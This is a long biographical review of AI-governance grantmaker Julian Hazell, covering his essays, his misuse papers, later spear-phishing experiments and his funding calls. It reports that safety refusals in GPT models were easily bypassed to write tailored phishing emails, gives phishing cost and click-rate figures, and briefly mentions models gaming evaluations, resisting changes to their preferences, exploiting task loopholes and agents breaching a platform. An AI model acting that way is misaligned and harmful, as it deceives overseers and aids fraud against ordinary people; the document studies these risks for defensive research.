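# Julian Hazell: from Oxford and GovAI to funding AI governance

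## Education and career, from McGill to the Astralis Foundation

Julian Hazell helps fund AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. He studied economics, wrote about charitable giving, and then moved into research, publishing two papers on the misuse of AI in 2023. In August of that year he became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, finding, investigating and recommending projects for it to support. Hazell has called Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the largest funder of AI safety "by a wide margin". He left in early 2026 for the Astralis Foundation, a smaller European funder.

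Grantmakers have much influence over which organisations get started in a young field, but most publish little about how they choose. Hazell wrote publicly before he became a grantmaker, while he was doing that work and after he changed employers, so readers can compare what he thought the dangers of AI were with what he later wanted to fund.

### From charitable giving to AI

Hazell earned his undergraduate degree at McGill University in Montreal. Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*, a staff profile from late 2025, lists it as a BA in economics. An older profile, Giving What We Can's *Julian Hazell*, lists it as "economics and management".

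That second profile dates from his time as a content and research associate at Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge a share of their income, usually a tenth, to charities they judge effective. Hazell has said he held the job in 2021 and called it one of his first introductions to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He seems to have stayed into 2022. His account on the movement's forum, under the name JulianHazell, posted an appeal for people to write for Giving What We Can in February 2022 and asked readers in April what the organisation should cover.

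At the same time, he was studying for an MSc in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. His subject was the economics of online charitable giving, particularly why online charity markets might be inefficient and what could improve them. Giving What We Can's account of his interests does not mention AI. Neither profile gives a date for the degree, but Hazell has written that he finished graduate school before starting at Open Philanthropy.

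Hazell's forum posts shifted from mostly charitable giving to mostly AI around the start of 2023. In June 2021 he asked whether people should be private or public about their donations, and reviewed new data on money and happiness. Through 2022 he wrote mostly about giving, including why it complements direct work on the world's problems and how readers had changed their minds about where to donate. On 3 February 2023 he posted about China as an AI power, and most of his listed posts since then have been about AI. His forum profile still reflects his older interest, introducing him as a "hater of factory farms, enjoyer of effective charities".

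Hazell moved from charity markets to AI governance by way of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began inside the University of Oxford and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its researchers study how governments and companies can manage the risks of advanced AI, and it also trains newcomers to the field. Coefficient Giving lists two posts for Hazell there, summer research fellow and research assistant, but gives no years. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022), fellows are early-career people who spend three months on a supervised research project, some of them in an area entirely new to them, as AI governance may have been to Hazell. His fellowship was most likely in summer 2022, because by March 2023 he had written an essay on the risks of AI, which he said he wanted to show friends and family who asked what he did for work.

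### Two posts from early 2023

The China post condensed a blog essay of more than 6,000 words, which Hazell called a relatively shallow dive. He gave each conclusion a probability. He put 60% on the main one, that China was then overhyped as an AI superpower, and 90% on the claim that Chinese progress was still worth watching.

His argument was mainly about hardware. Some of the most promising routes to transformative AI (his preferred term for AI that could transform the world) needed enormous computing power. China struggled to make advanced chips, and the US government had recently acted to stop it from buying them. Hazell also thought Chinese research in the most important areas, such as deep learning and the transformer architecture behind today's language models, was less impressive than headlines suggested. Chinese scientists who went abroad tended not to return, and a slowing economy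 would make big speculative projects harder to justify politically. He was 70% confident that the United States was much more likely to develop transformative AI first. He thought this mattered for AI governance because the actors most worth influencing are probably those most likely to build the technology first.

The essay also listed what would change his mind, including a cutting-edge discovery from a Chinese laboratory, a large return of researchers from abroad, and proof that money could buy AI progress. The most damaging item on the list was the possibility that transformative AI would need less computing power than people thought, or could run on the older generation of chips that China can make at home, because most of the case for discounting China rested on its chip shortage.

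One reader pointed out that China had already produced a major architectural discovery: Kaiming He was working at Microsoft's research laboratory there in 2015 when he invented residual networks, whose central idea is now part of every transformer. Another objected that Hazell had put a single figure of 65% on three separate claims: that China could still be important in second or third place, that second place might mean a lag of only a year or two, and that the gap would probably grow. Hazell then gave the claims separate figures of 90%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these as if the claims were independent gives 64.8%, so his original figure holds up as a judgement on all three together, although nobody could have told from his wording that he meant it that way.

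Seven weeks later, on 25 March 2023, he posted a much longer essay making the case for AI risk to people with no background in the subject. It argues that transformative AI may arrive soon, that nobody knows how to reliably control the goals AI systems learn, and that systems pursuing the wrong goals could cause harm or even catastrophe.

He based the first claim on scaling. Models had kept improving as they grew larger and were trained with more computing power, and he saw no reason why the trend should suddenly stop, although he quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought that scale alone would never produce real comprehension. For dates, he cited Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose median estimate was then 2040, and a survey of machine learning researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059.

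The second claim followed from how machine learning works. Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot directly see why it produces a given output. They therefore can neither set its goal precisely nor check which goal it has learned. As evidence that this was already causing trouble, Hazell cited a collection of cases in which AI systems had earned high scores by exploiting loopholes in their tasks, as well as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened its users earlier that year.

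A sceptic would question the step from there to catastrophe, and Hazell was fairly open about the difficulty. He granted that GPT-4, the leading model of the day, did not appear to have goals in any meaningful sense. But he argued that developers would want to build systems with goals because they would be useful, and he quoted a Microsoft research report that called giving language models agency an important direction for future work. The danger therefore depended on a forecast about what companies would choose to build, as well as on the technical facts. He compared humans to chimpanzees, whose habitat people destroy without malice, simply because people are more capable and want something else.

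Hazell recommended more research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on making models' inner workings easier to understand. He also recommended broader public discussion, monitoring AI progress, and considering a slower pace. A reader who had just written a policy memo on the same topic complained that such explainers rarely cite anything a government staffer could use. Hazell agreed that it was not ideal for so much of the field's good work to be shared through forums.

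Hazell discusses deliberate misuse only briefly in the essay. His example is a small pharmaceutical company whose researchers inverted the toxicity filter on their drug-design software and six hours later had a list of 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them novel. He noted that making the molecules might be far harder. Both his research papers that year were about this kind of misuse, in which people misuse systems that work as designed.

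### Grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation that funds causes including global health, farm animal welfare and preventing catastrophes from AI and biotechnology. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff investigate projects and recommend grants. When it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it was also seeking to advise donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. Some of the projects it supports are now prominent. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. She wrote that the next wave of such funding is held up until AI companies list on the stock market.

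Hazell joined the AI governance and policy team as a program associate in August 2023. He explained why in a March 2026 essay written to persuade more people to become grantmakers. He wanted a job in AI safety, and this was "the only one available to me at the moment". His savings were also running out, and he admired people who worked there, including Luke Muehlhauser and Cotra, whose forecast he had used in spring 2023. He wrote that part of him wished he could say he had reasoned his way to grantmaking from first principles.

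Hazell came to believe that grantmaking was the best use of his time only after he joined Open Philanthropy, though by his own account this happened quickly. His later advocacy for the profession therefore draws on first-hand knowledge, but he was already working in it when he formed that view.

By November 2025 he was a senior program associate. According to Coefficient Giving, he led investigations of grants for communications strategy, research on law, tests of what AI systems can do, technical work on AI governance, and programmes that bring new people into AI safety. This was a much wider range than his own research, which had dealt with misuse. He also took part in hiring and wrote public calls for applicants and proposals.

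He left in early 2026, probably around February. In his March essay, he wrote that he had left "a few weeks ago" after two and a half years. There was no public quarrel, and in the same essay he called himself "still very bullish" on his old employer and recommended it to job seekers. His forum profile, JulianHazell, still lists him as working on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, though he no longer works there and the organization has changed its name.

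### Astralis Foundation

In March 2026 Hazell wrote that he would soon join the Astralis Foundation to work on its grantmaking strategy. He described the foundation as newer and smaller than Coefficient Giving, but growing. In an early recruitment notice, Astralis described itself as a new funding initiative led by a major European philanthropist. It expected $15 million to $45 million in its first year and a team of five to ten, and hoped to be a leading AI safety funder within three years of launch.

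By the time the Astralis Foundation published a later advertisement, *AI Governance Fund Lead*, it had become a foundation with many donors. It had raised more than $20 million from 15 of them, mostly entrepreneurs, and passed the money on to 14 organisations. Its staff worked from London, Stockholm, Vienna and New York. Its Shared Horizons fund, for AI governance outside the United States, had given $5.8 million from five donors to 11 organisations in its pilot stage. The foundation argued that money and expertise were scarce in Europe and China relative to the influence their rules would have on AI, and that European funding was especially valuable there.

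Hazell went on to work for Astralis. The foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 23 October 2026, lists him and Oscar Delaney as its drafters. It doesn't give their job titles, so the best description of his post is still his own phrase from March about grantmaking strategy. Astralis ran the call with another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, and expected to give out around $10 million, most of it in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The expected total is nearly twice what Shared Horizons had spent in its whole pilot. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote one of the 2023 misuse papers with Hazell, is one of the call's six advisers.

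The call concerns countries such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are unlikely to build the most advanced AI themselves. Hazell and Delaney argue that these countries still have bargaining power through their place in the chip supply chain, capital, markets, diplomats and talent. They cite what such countries have already done, including the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body whose model other countries copied. They want projects that would help these governments understand what is at stake, build leverage and use it to make AI safer, and help the great powers coordinate.

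The premises of Hazell's work have changed considerably since his 2023 posts. The call opens with the statement that the United States and China dominate AI development, and adds that the first systems able to set off very rapid progress will almost certainly come from one of the two. In 2023, Hazell thought China was overhyped and expected it to fall further behind, though he never wrote it off. Both views could have been right at the time, but the call plainly gives China more weight. His timelines have also shortened. He once cited medians of 2040 and 2059, but he and Delaney now expect that systems capable of automating AI research will likely exist within a decade, with a serious possibility of much sooner. Astralis Foundation promised applicants a final decision within eight weeks, so the last decisions are due by mid-December 2026.

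## The 2023 papers on AI misuse and spear phishing

Hazell published both his research papers on misuse in spring 2023, while he was at GovAI and the Oxford Internet Institute. He and Markus Anderljung, a colleague at GovAI, wrote a general account of when society should limit what AI systems can do or who can use them. He then worked alone to test how cheaply language models could write fraudulent emails to particular people.

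*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harm, and focus on cases most people would recognise as harmful.

### When to restrict a capability

They divided the path from an AI system to a harm into steps, which they called the Misuse Chain. Someone first needs the right capabilities, which usually include more than an AI model. For example, a person who uses AI to design a poison still has to obtain the ingredients and make it. The next steps are the misuse itself, the harm it causes, and other people's response. Companies and governments can intervene at any step. They can change which capabilities exist and who has them, for instance by removing sexual images from an image generator's training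 data or checking customers' identities. Once misuse is under way, they can limit the damage by labelling fake images or screening messages, and they can punish the offender afterwards.

Acting early also hinders honest people, because they use the same models. Anderljung and Hazell described a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" between how much harmful use a restriction prevents and how much legitimate use it blocks, and expressed it as a product of two ratios.

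> Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio
>
> Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
>
> Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction tells them apart. Multiplied together, they give the harm removed divided by the benefit lost, so a result above one favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it. (The paper's definition of the Targetedness Ratio in words has the fraction upside down. The equation is the version that fits the rest of the argument.)

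OpenAI's tool for recognising AI-written text had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, and Anderljung and Hazell thought it might not be targeted enough. A misuse filter with the same rates would stop 26% of misuse and 9% of legitimate use, giving it a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9. It would do more good than harm only if misuse did at least 35% as much harm as legitimate use did good. A general-purpose chatbot would reach that level only if its misuse did a great deal of harm, but DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from photographs of people, would easily exceed it.

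For most systems, though, nobody has these numbers. Anderljung and Hazell said future research should estimate them, and their advice on when to restrict capabilities is qualitative. The formula is useful mainly for showing which quantity two people disagree about.

Anderljung and Hazell generally preferred to intervene late in the chain of events leading to harm, when people know more about what is going on. For example, a chatbot's developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or a security professional. They thought restrictions on capabilities were warranted when later measures were insufficient, the potential harm was high, and the intervention could be targeted. The abstract joins these conditions with "and", but the body treats each one as strengthening the case for restrictions.

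"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" uses nuclear weapons as an example of a threat against which later defences are weak. Missile defence is difficult and can itself raise the risk of conflict, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. Some of the best-targeted measures leave misuse possible but make it easier to trace. For example, a hidden watermark in AI-generated images hardly affects honest users but helps social media platforms find the fakes.

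Anderljung and Hazell applied this to three cases. One was the drug-design software from Hazell's March 2023 essay, which could also design toxins. Because the harm could be severe and defence is hard, they favoured structured access, in which a provider offers a model through a controlled service and can monitor and limit its use. The provider could block highly toxic outputs, make exceptions for approved researchers and keep records for the police. Even so, they thought controls on making the chemicals probably mattered more. For harmful images, they expected filters on users' requests to catch many more harmless requests than harmful ones, and had more hope for watermarks.

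Their remaining case was spear phishing, sending fraudulent messages tailored to one person to make them reveal information or open a harmful file. It fits the conditions least well. A spear phishing email can look much like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write the first would often refuse to write the second, and a determined attacker could retrain a model to comply. Anderljung and Hazell introduced all three cases as warranting targeted restrictions, but on phishing they said only that some "may still be warranted". They thought better email security might do more.

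### An email for every MP

Hazell's paper *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* appeared in May 2023. He revised it in December and retitled it *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, dropping the claim about effectively scaling campaigns from the title.

Hazell started with the Wikipedia pages of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 condensed them into short biographies, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote a different message for each of more than 600 MPs. OpenAI had trained both models to refuse harmful requests, but he got past the safeguards easily.

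He compared the results with those of other models. The older GPT-3 wrote a message that could have gone to any MP. GPT-3.5's message was still rather vague, while GPT-4's included details of the target's career, family background and political values. An open model based on one that Meta had released was superficially about as good as GPT-3.5, but it was much less consistent, and some of its messages were irrelevant.

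Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and he took a few hours to carry out the key steps, from collecting the information to generating hundreds of emails. This is one of the paper's stronger findings, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the emails. But he studied AI misuse for a living, so he was not a typical beginner.

Hazell's cost figures are tiny but not quite consistent. In the abstract, each email costs a fraction of a cent. In the text, it costs less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and "a few cents" with models like GPT-4, and a GPT-4 example in the appendix costs two cents, so the abstract's figure holds only for the cheaper model. With Claude, then the most capable model from the AI company Anthropic, he estimated that 1,000 emails would cost $10, or one cent each, and take under two hours. The time matches the appendix, where a Claude email takes seven seconds,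 or about an hour and 57 minutes for 1,000. At two cents each, GPT-4 emails to 600 MPs would have cost $12. These figures exclude the cost of sending the emails or using a stolen password.

Hazell was more interested in how low costs change an attacker's choice of victim. He drew on 2010 work by Cormac Herley, who distinguished attacks that scale from those that cost extra for each target. Researching a person by hand takes time, so an attacker who does it must be selective and goes after the few people with the most wealth and power. An attack is worth trying when the likely gain exceeds its cost. If the cost falls to a few cents, it becomes worth sending personal messages to the far larger number of people who have much less to steal.

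MPs were an odd choice for Hazell's demonstration because they are already among the most valuable targets, and each has a public biography that most people lack. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about the ordinary people at the centre of his economic argument.

Hazell also did not test whether the emails would have worked. He sent none of them and judged their quality himself, conceding that parts were "exaggerated or contrived". His conclusion nevertheless describes the work as "empirically testing the efficacy" of language models for spear phishing, although he tested only whether they could produce plausible messages cheaply. As a sign that criminals had already taken up the technology, he cited the security company Darktrace, which had seen novel social engineering attacks (those that work by deceiving people) rise by 135% among its customers between January and February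 2023. This is weak evidence because it covers only one company and a one-month rise.

### Tests on real recipients

Newer models have since replaced all the models Hazell tested, and few people now doubt that AI can write a fluent, personalized email for a few cents. Later researchers studied whether people fall for such emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One received an ordinary spam message, reworked until it got past email filters, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two, an AI system researched each person online and wrote an individual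 email, and in one of these groups a human could correct the email before it was sent. In the spam group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the expert group, 54% in the group with AI alone and 56% in the group with AI and human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

The groups had about 25 people each, so the two-point difference between the AI groups is equivalent to half a person. More importantly, the human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, inviting students to join research projects. The AI's individually tailored emails did as well as a good general message to students, but the trial didn't compare them with emails from an expert who had researched each target.

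A much larger experiment did make that comparison. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Their system started with only an email address, searched the web for it and used the results to write a message. They listed Hazell's paper among earlier work on spear phishing and said it "remains conceptual", because nobody received his emails.

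| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues' trial | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by humans for the target or group | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

Both studies support Hazell's basic claim that AI can personalise emails cheaply and that personalisation makes people more likely to click, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. I give more weight to the 10% than the 54%, since the sample was far bigger and the recipients had not volunteered to receive targeted emails. People also did far better than the AI when they wrote to individuals. However, Czybik and colleagues deliberately modelled an unsophisticated attacker and regard their result as a lower bound.

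The people who clicked most had only a low to medium amount of information about them online. This supports Hazell's argument about ordinary targets, because an attacker can write a persuasive email to someone who has no Wikipedia biography.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit from each phishing email. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing because they lacked a good figure for fraud. With a 54% click rate, each email is then worth about $1.72. A human expert's half hour on each email costs $17 at average American wages or $2.74 at Russian ones, so the work loses money in both countries. The automated system needs five cents and a minute of someone's time per email, and is profitable in both.

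That result depends heavily on the click rate. At the 10% that Czybik and colleagues found, the same email is worth only 32 cents, which is still profitable for an attacker on Russian wages but not for one on American wages. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building such a system costs about $16,000, which an attacker on Russian wages would recover after targeting about 10,000 people. At a 10% click rate, the attacker would have to target about 90,000. Cheap personalisation still widens the pool of worthwhile targets, but by less than the small trial implies.

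Other recent studies mostly agree that AI-written messages are convincing. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found them less suspicious than real phishing emails, and better personalised messages tended to arouse less suspicion. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people were more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than human-written ones, the opposite of what Czybik and colleagues found for individually written emails. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of harm. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, described an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that favours measuring how many people give away their passwords or report the message.

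### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

AI's ability to write convincing phishing emails may not change much if criminals already had no trouble writing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that researchers too often measure risk by a model's harmful abilities, without asking how often criminals will use them or how much damage will follow. Phishing was one of their main examples, and they cited Hazell's paper.

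Lukošiūtė and Swanda pointed out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. They reasoned that if losing free domains matters that much, writing the emails is probably not what holds attackers back. They also cited Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. They allowed that criminals might instead be adopting the technology slowly.

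This is a good objection to treating Hazell's demonstration as a forecast of more phishing overall. It is weaker against his claim about spear phishing, which is too small a share of all phishing to have much effect on total counts. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. On that estimate, a tenfold increase in spear phishing would add less than 1% to the total.

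Signs of adoption have increased. In *SoK*, a review of 56 studies that has since been updated, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. They also cite $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. Signs of AI use don't show that an email was personalised or worked better, so the high percentage is compatible with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view. Chen and colleagues also repeat industry figures of 54% for AI-enabled phishing and 12% for traditional phishing. These match the results of Heiding and colleagues' trial and probably come from it, in which case they add no new evidence.

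### Controlled access and better email security

Hazell proposed structured access as one remedy. A company that offers its model through a controlled service can ban abusers and help the police trace criminal messages to an account. He suggested a small model could sort requests by risk and pass the suspicious ones to a more capable model for review.

This plan would not cover open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Hazell recognised this, but wrote that it was not yet clear whether open models could do enough harm to justify banning them, and recommended monitoring them carefully. He thought structured access would remain worthwhile as long as the best closed models stayed well ahead of open ones.

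That lead now offers little protection against phishing. Czybik and colleagues used only open models running on their own computers, because they reasoned that an attacker would want to avoid a monitored service, and still reached a 10% click rate at about three cents an email. An attacker only needs a model that can write a persuasive message, and open models can already do this, even if closed ones remain better. Hazell's argument for structured access is stronger for misuses that still require the most advanced systems.

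His other remedy, using language models to screen incoming email, works regardless of which model wrote the message. Such a system can detect a misspelt web address or an email that doesn't sound like the colleague who supposedly sent it. Hazell later returned to defensive technology as a grantmaker.

Heiding and colleagues tested the idea with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught all of the elaborate messages written by human experts, but only 81% of everyday phishing. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence that the model rarely flags honest mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of honest mail, a rate few offices would accept, would still make no mistakes on 18 emails about one time in twenty. In terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the test measured the harm prevented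 much better than the legitimate use blocked.

Chen and colleagues compared ten detectors and concluded that researchers need to test defences against emails generated by different models and methods. Czybik and colleagues doubt that detection alone will be enough. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of them work, summarised their advice, which is to make personal information harder to link to individuals, include personalised attacks in staff training, and assume that some accounts will be compromised and limit the damage. Hazell took a similar view in 2023, writing that stopping all phishing was probably impossible and that reducing the harm was a more realistic aim.

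## What he asked people to build and apply for at Open Philanthropy

Three months after posting the phishing paper, Hazell started work at Open Philanthropy, and from then on he wrote mostly for people who might apply for its funding. He described the career changers he hoped would apply, announced what his team would consider funding, and listed organisations he wanted someone to start. Coefficient Giving lists the areas where he led grant investigations, but public grant pages seldom name the investigator, so his writing shows his priorities better than any list of grants.

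### Twelve people he wanted to hear from

Four months into the job, Hazell described twelve hypothetical applicants to an Open Philanthropy programme that pays for career changes in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023). The programme funds activities such as graduate study, unpaid internships and time spent exploring a new field. He based the list partly on conversations with AI governance experts about the kinds of people the field lacked.

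Three of the twelve came from the technology industry: a hardware engineer from a chip or cloud company, a machine learning researcher, and a security specialist who had protected sensitive data at a large firm. Five had backgrounds suited to government and law. He wanted a Washington policy professional with a record of changing policy, a national security expert who knew treaties, a technology lawyer, a specialist in technical standards, and an experienced manager ready to move into policy. The other four were an academic who could found a research institute, a biologist with biosecurity experience, a growth economist, and a good writer suited to journalism.

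Nearly all of these people would be leaving an established career. Hazell had entered the field through a fellowship for beginners, but as a funder he mostly saw a need for people who already had knowledge the field needed, such as how chips work or how a bill passes.

### Spending AI on defence

In April 2024 Hazell addressed AI companies, using the term "cognitive assets" for the quantity and quality of artificial thinking a company can use over a given period. For language models, this means how many tokens (small pieces of text) the company can generate and how valuable they are in the real world. Computing power mostly determines the number of tokens, and the models' abilities determine their value.

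A company can sell this thinking to customers, or use it to develop better training methods and chips, which let it produce still more. Hazell feared that this loop could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or years, before anyone had prepared for them. He asked developers to commit a "non-trivial fraction" of their cognitive assets to defensive acceleration, which means developing the technologies and institutions that protect people faster. The computation would go to alignment research, policy design, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Companies could write the commitment into their charters or put a safety-focused body in charge of a share of their assets.

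Hazell acknowledged that a company that did this might fall behind one that didn't, and suggested that developers coordinate through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A reader pointed out that how far the company falls behind depends on how long the race lasts. If a company that reinvests everything doubles its assets every year, and one that spends half on safety doubles them every two years, a careful company that starts with four times its rival's assets will be caught in four years. The pledge is therefore much easier to defend if transformative AI is close and the careful companies are already ahead.

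Hazell pointed to OpenAI as a precedent, giving it credit for committing 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI. One reader quoted his sentence about this and replied "lol". Hazell suggested little about how outsiders could check whether a company was keeping such a promise, though he returned to the problem in 2025.

### An open call for proposals

On 17 July 2024, Hazell's forum account, JulianHazell, announced a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications, from the AI governance and policy team. Anyone could apply, from any country. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* had six subject areas:

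- **Technical AI governance:** tools and technical research that make rules workable, such as tests of what models can do and ways to keep them from being stolen.
- **Policy development:** government proposals with enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement them.
- **Frontier company policy:** practices that leading AI developers could adopt or governments could require, including incident reporting and outside audits.
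- **International AI governance:** ways for the most important states to coordinate.
- **Law:** questions such as liability and antitrust, and the drafting of sound legislation.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** research on how quickly AI might advance and how it might cause a catastrophe.

The team would pay for research, training programmes, the general running costs of established organisations, and some other projects, but only if the work was relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. Its examples of training programmes included GovAI's summer and winter fellowships, so Hazell was inviting funding applications from the kind of programme that had given him his start.

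Applicants began with an expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy suggested should take no more than an hour. Staff looked mainly at whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and at the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. They aimed to reply within three weeks. Those invited to continue then spent perhaps two to six hours on a full proposal, and within another three weeks the team would decide whether to investigate it. During an investigation, the applicant worked with a grantmaker to refine the plan and settle a budget, while the team looked harder at cost and at what could go wrong.

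First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The team preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders, and it discouraged new organisations with broad or multiple aims. Good Ventures might fund a successful project, or the team might recommend it to one of more than 20 other philanthropists.

### Ten projects in search of founders

Hazell started a newsletter, *Secret Third Thing*, while he was at Open Philanthropy. Its entry in the Reletter directory includes two essays that preceded his list of ten projects. "You actually can just go build defensive tech" begins by observing that the mood in AI policy had changed since 2023, when people could hold an AI safety summit and get important figures to sign statements about future risks. The title points to an alternative that does not depend on summits. "It would be unfortunate if powerful AIs were stolen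 by bad guys" opens with a joke in which Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Yoshua Bengio, Hazell and several others walk into a bar and all give the same answer. They disagree about much in AI, so Hazell evidently saw security as a cause with unusually wide support.

He reused the second title word for word as his reason for wanting the first project in "Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on", published on 24 July 2025.

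| Project | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI security field-building | Teach experienced security engineers to protect advanced AI from theft and tampering |
| Technical AI governance research organisation | Work out how to enforce and verify rules on AI |
| Tracking AI agents "in the wild" | Look for deceptive or other misaligned behaviour in systems already in use |
| AI safety communications consultancy | Help safety organisations with writing, media and strategy |
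| AI lab monitor | Follow what leading developers do about safety and whether they keep to their own policies |
| Living literature reviews | Keep expert summaries of important topics up to date |
| $10 billion AI resilience plan | Prepare detailed plans for spending a very large safety budget |
| AI tools for fact-checking | Build transparent tools, such as a browser extension, and test them for bias |
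| AI auditors | Use AI agents to check whether developers comply with safety rules |
| AI economic impacts tracker | Measure how AI is changing productivity, hiring and work |

Hazell's case for AI risk in his March 2023 essay rested largely on argument. By 2025 he could point to models that had tried to prevent changes to their preferences and had gamed their evaluations. Most of this evidence still came from laboratories, and he wanted the project on AI agents to find out whether the same things were happening in ordinary use. Investigators could study anonymised logs with AI companies' help, interview heavy users, and set up honeypots, which are environments designed to tempt an agent into taking access or resources it shouldn't have. They would publish case studies and keep a public database limited to misalignment. Redwood Research later did similar work on a single incident when it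 investigated how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

The lab monitor would have filled the gap he described in his 2024 essay. Developers revise their safety policies often, and an important change can be buried in a long technical report. Hazell wanted someone "obsessively tracking these details" and explaining them to policymakers, company staff and the public, perhaps with a quarterly scorecard. He thought one very good person might be enough. The monitor would still depend heavily on what companies publish or employees will reveal, which is presumably why he advised founders to build relationships with current and former staff.

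An AI agent could see more than human auditors by reading a company's internal logs and checking its safety procedures more often, and the company could wipe the agent's memory afterwards to protect its secrets. But an attacker who gained control of the agent could make it certify unsafe practices or introduce vulnerabilities. Hazell expected that security staff might refuse to give any AI system that much access, and commented "honestly, fair enough". He included the idea because he thought it deserved more exploration, but he recommended it much more tentatively than the security training.

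For the $10 billion plan, he imagined a government or a group of donors suddenly deciding to spend heavily on AI safety, perhaps after a frightening incident. They would need programmes, budgets and timetables already prepared. He admitted that the amount was somewhat arbitrary.

One reader doubted the communications consultancy, arguing that organisations for which communication is essential should do it in-house, and that other organisations might do better to ignore it. Technical researchers mostly need to reach other researchers, who don't look for new methods in opinion pages. Hazell's case was strongest for small organisations that occasionally need to explain their work to the public but can't justify a permanent employee. He also insisted that at least one founder have worked at a communications firm, a stricter requirement than he set for most of the other projects.

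His team had already suggested several of the ideas in its 2024 call, including a database of AI incidents and a website tracking companies' safety commitments. Hazell acknowledged that people were working on similar projects and said he wanted more of them. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and that applying did not guarantee funding.

### The case for training programmes, and a closed door

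In August 2025, just over two years after joining Open Philanthropy, Hazell argued that training programmes were among the best uses of AI safety money. Employers were competing for a small number of people who could start work immediately, while many capable applicants lacked the knowledge and contacts to get hired. A three-month fellowship could provide both for three months' salary, and some former fellows would go on to train others. He also thought training was a safe investment when nobody knew which policies or research would matter most, because trained people can change direction.

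His main evidence was the rapid growth in applications to fellowships, which he had heard about from at least four organisations in about a year. This shows that many people want to enter the field, but not how much the fellowships help them, since strong applicants might have found work anyway. Hazell had also examined programme figures that he didn't publish.

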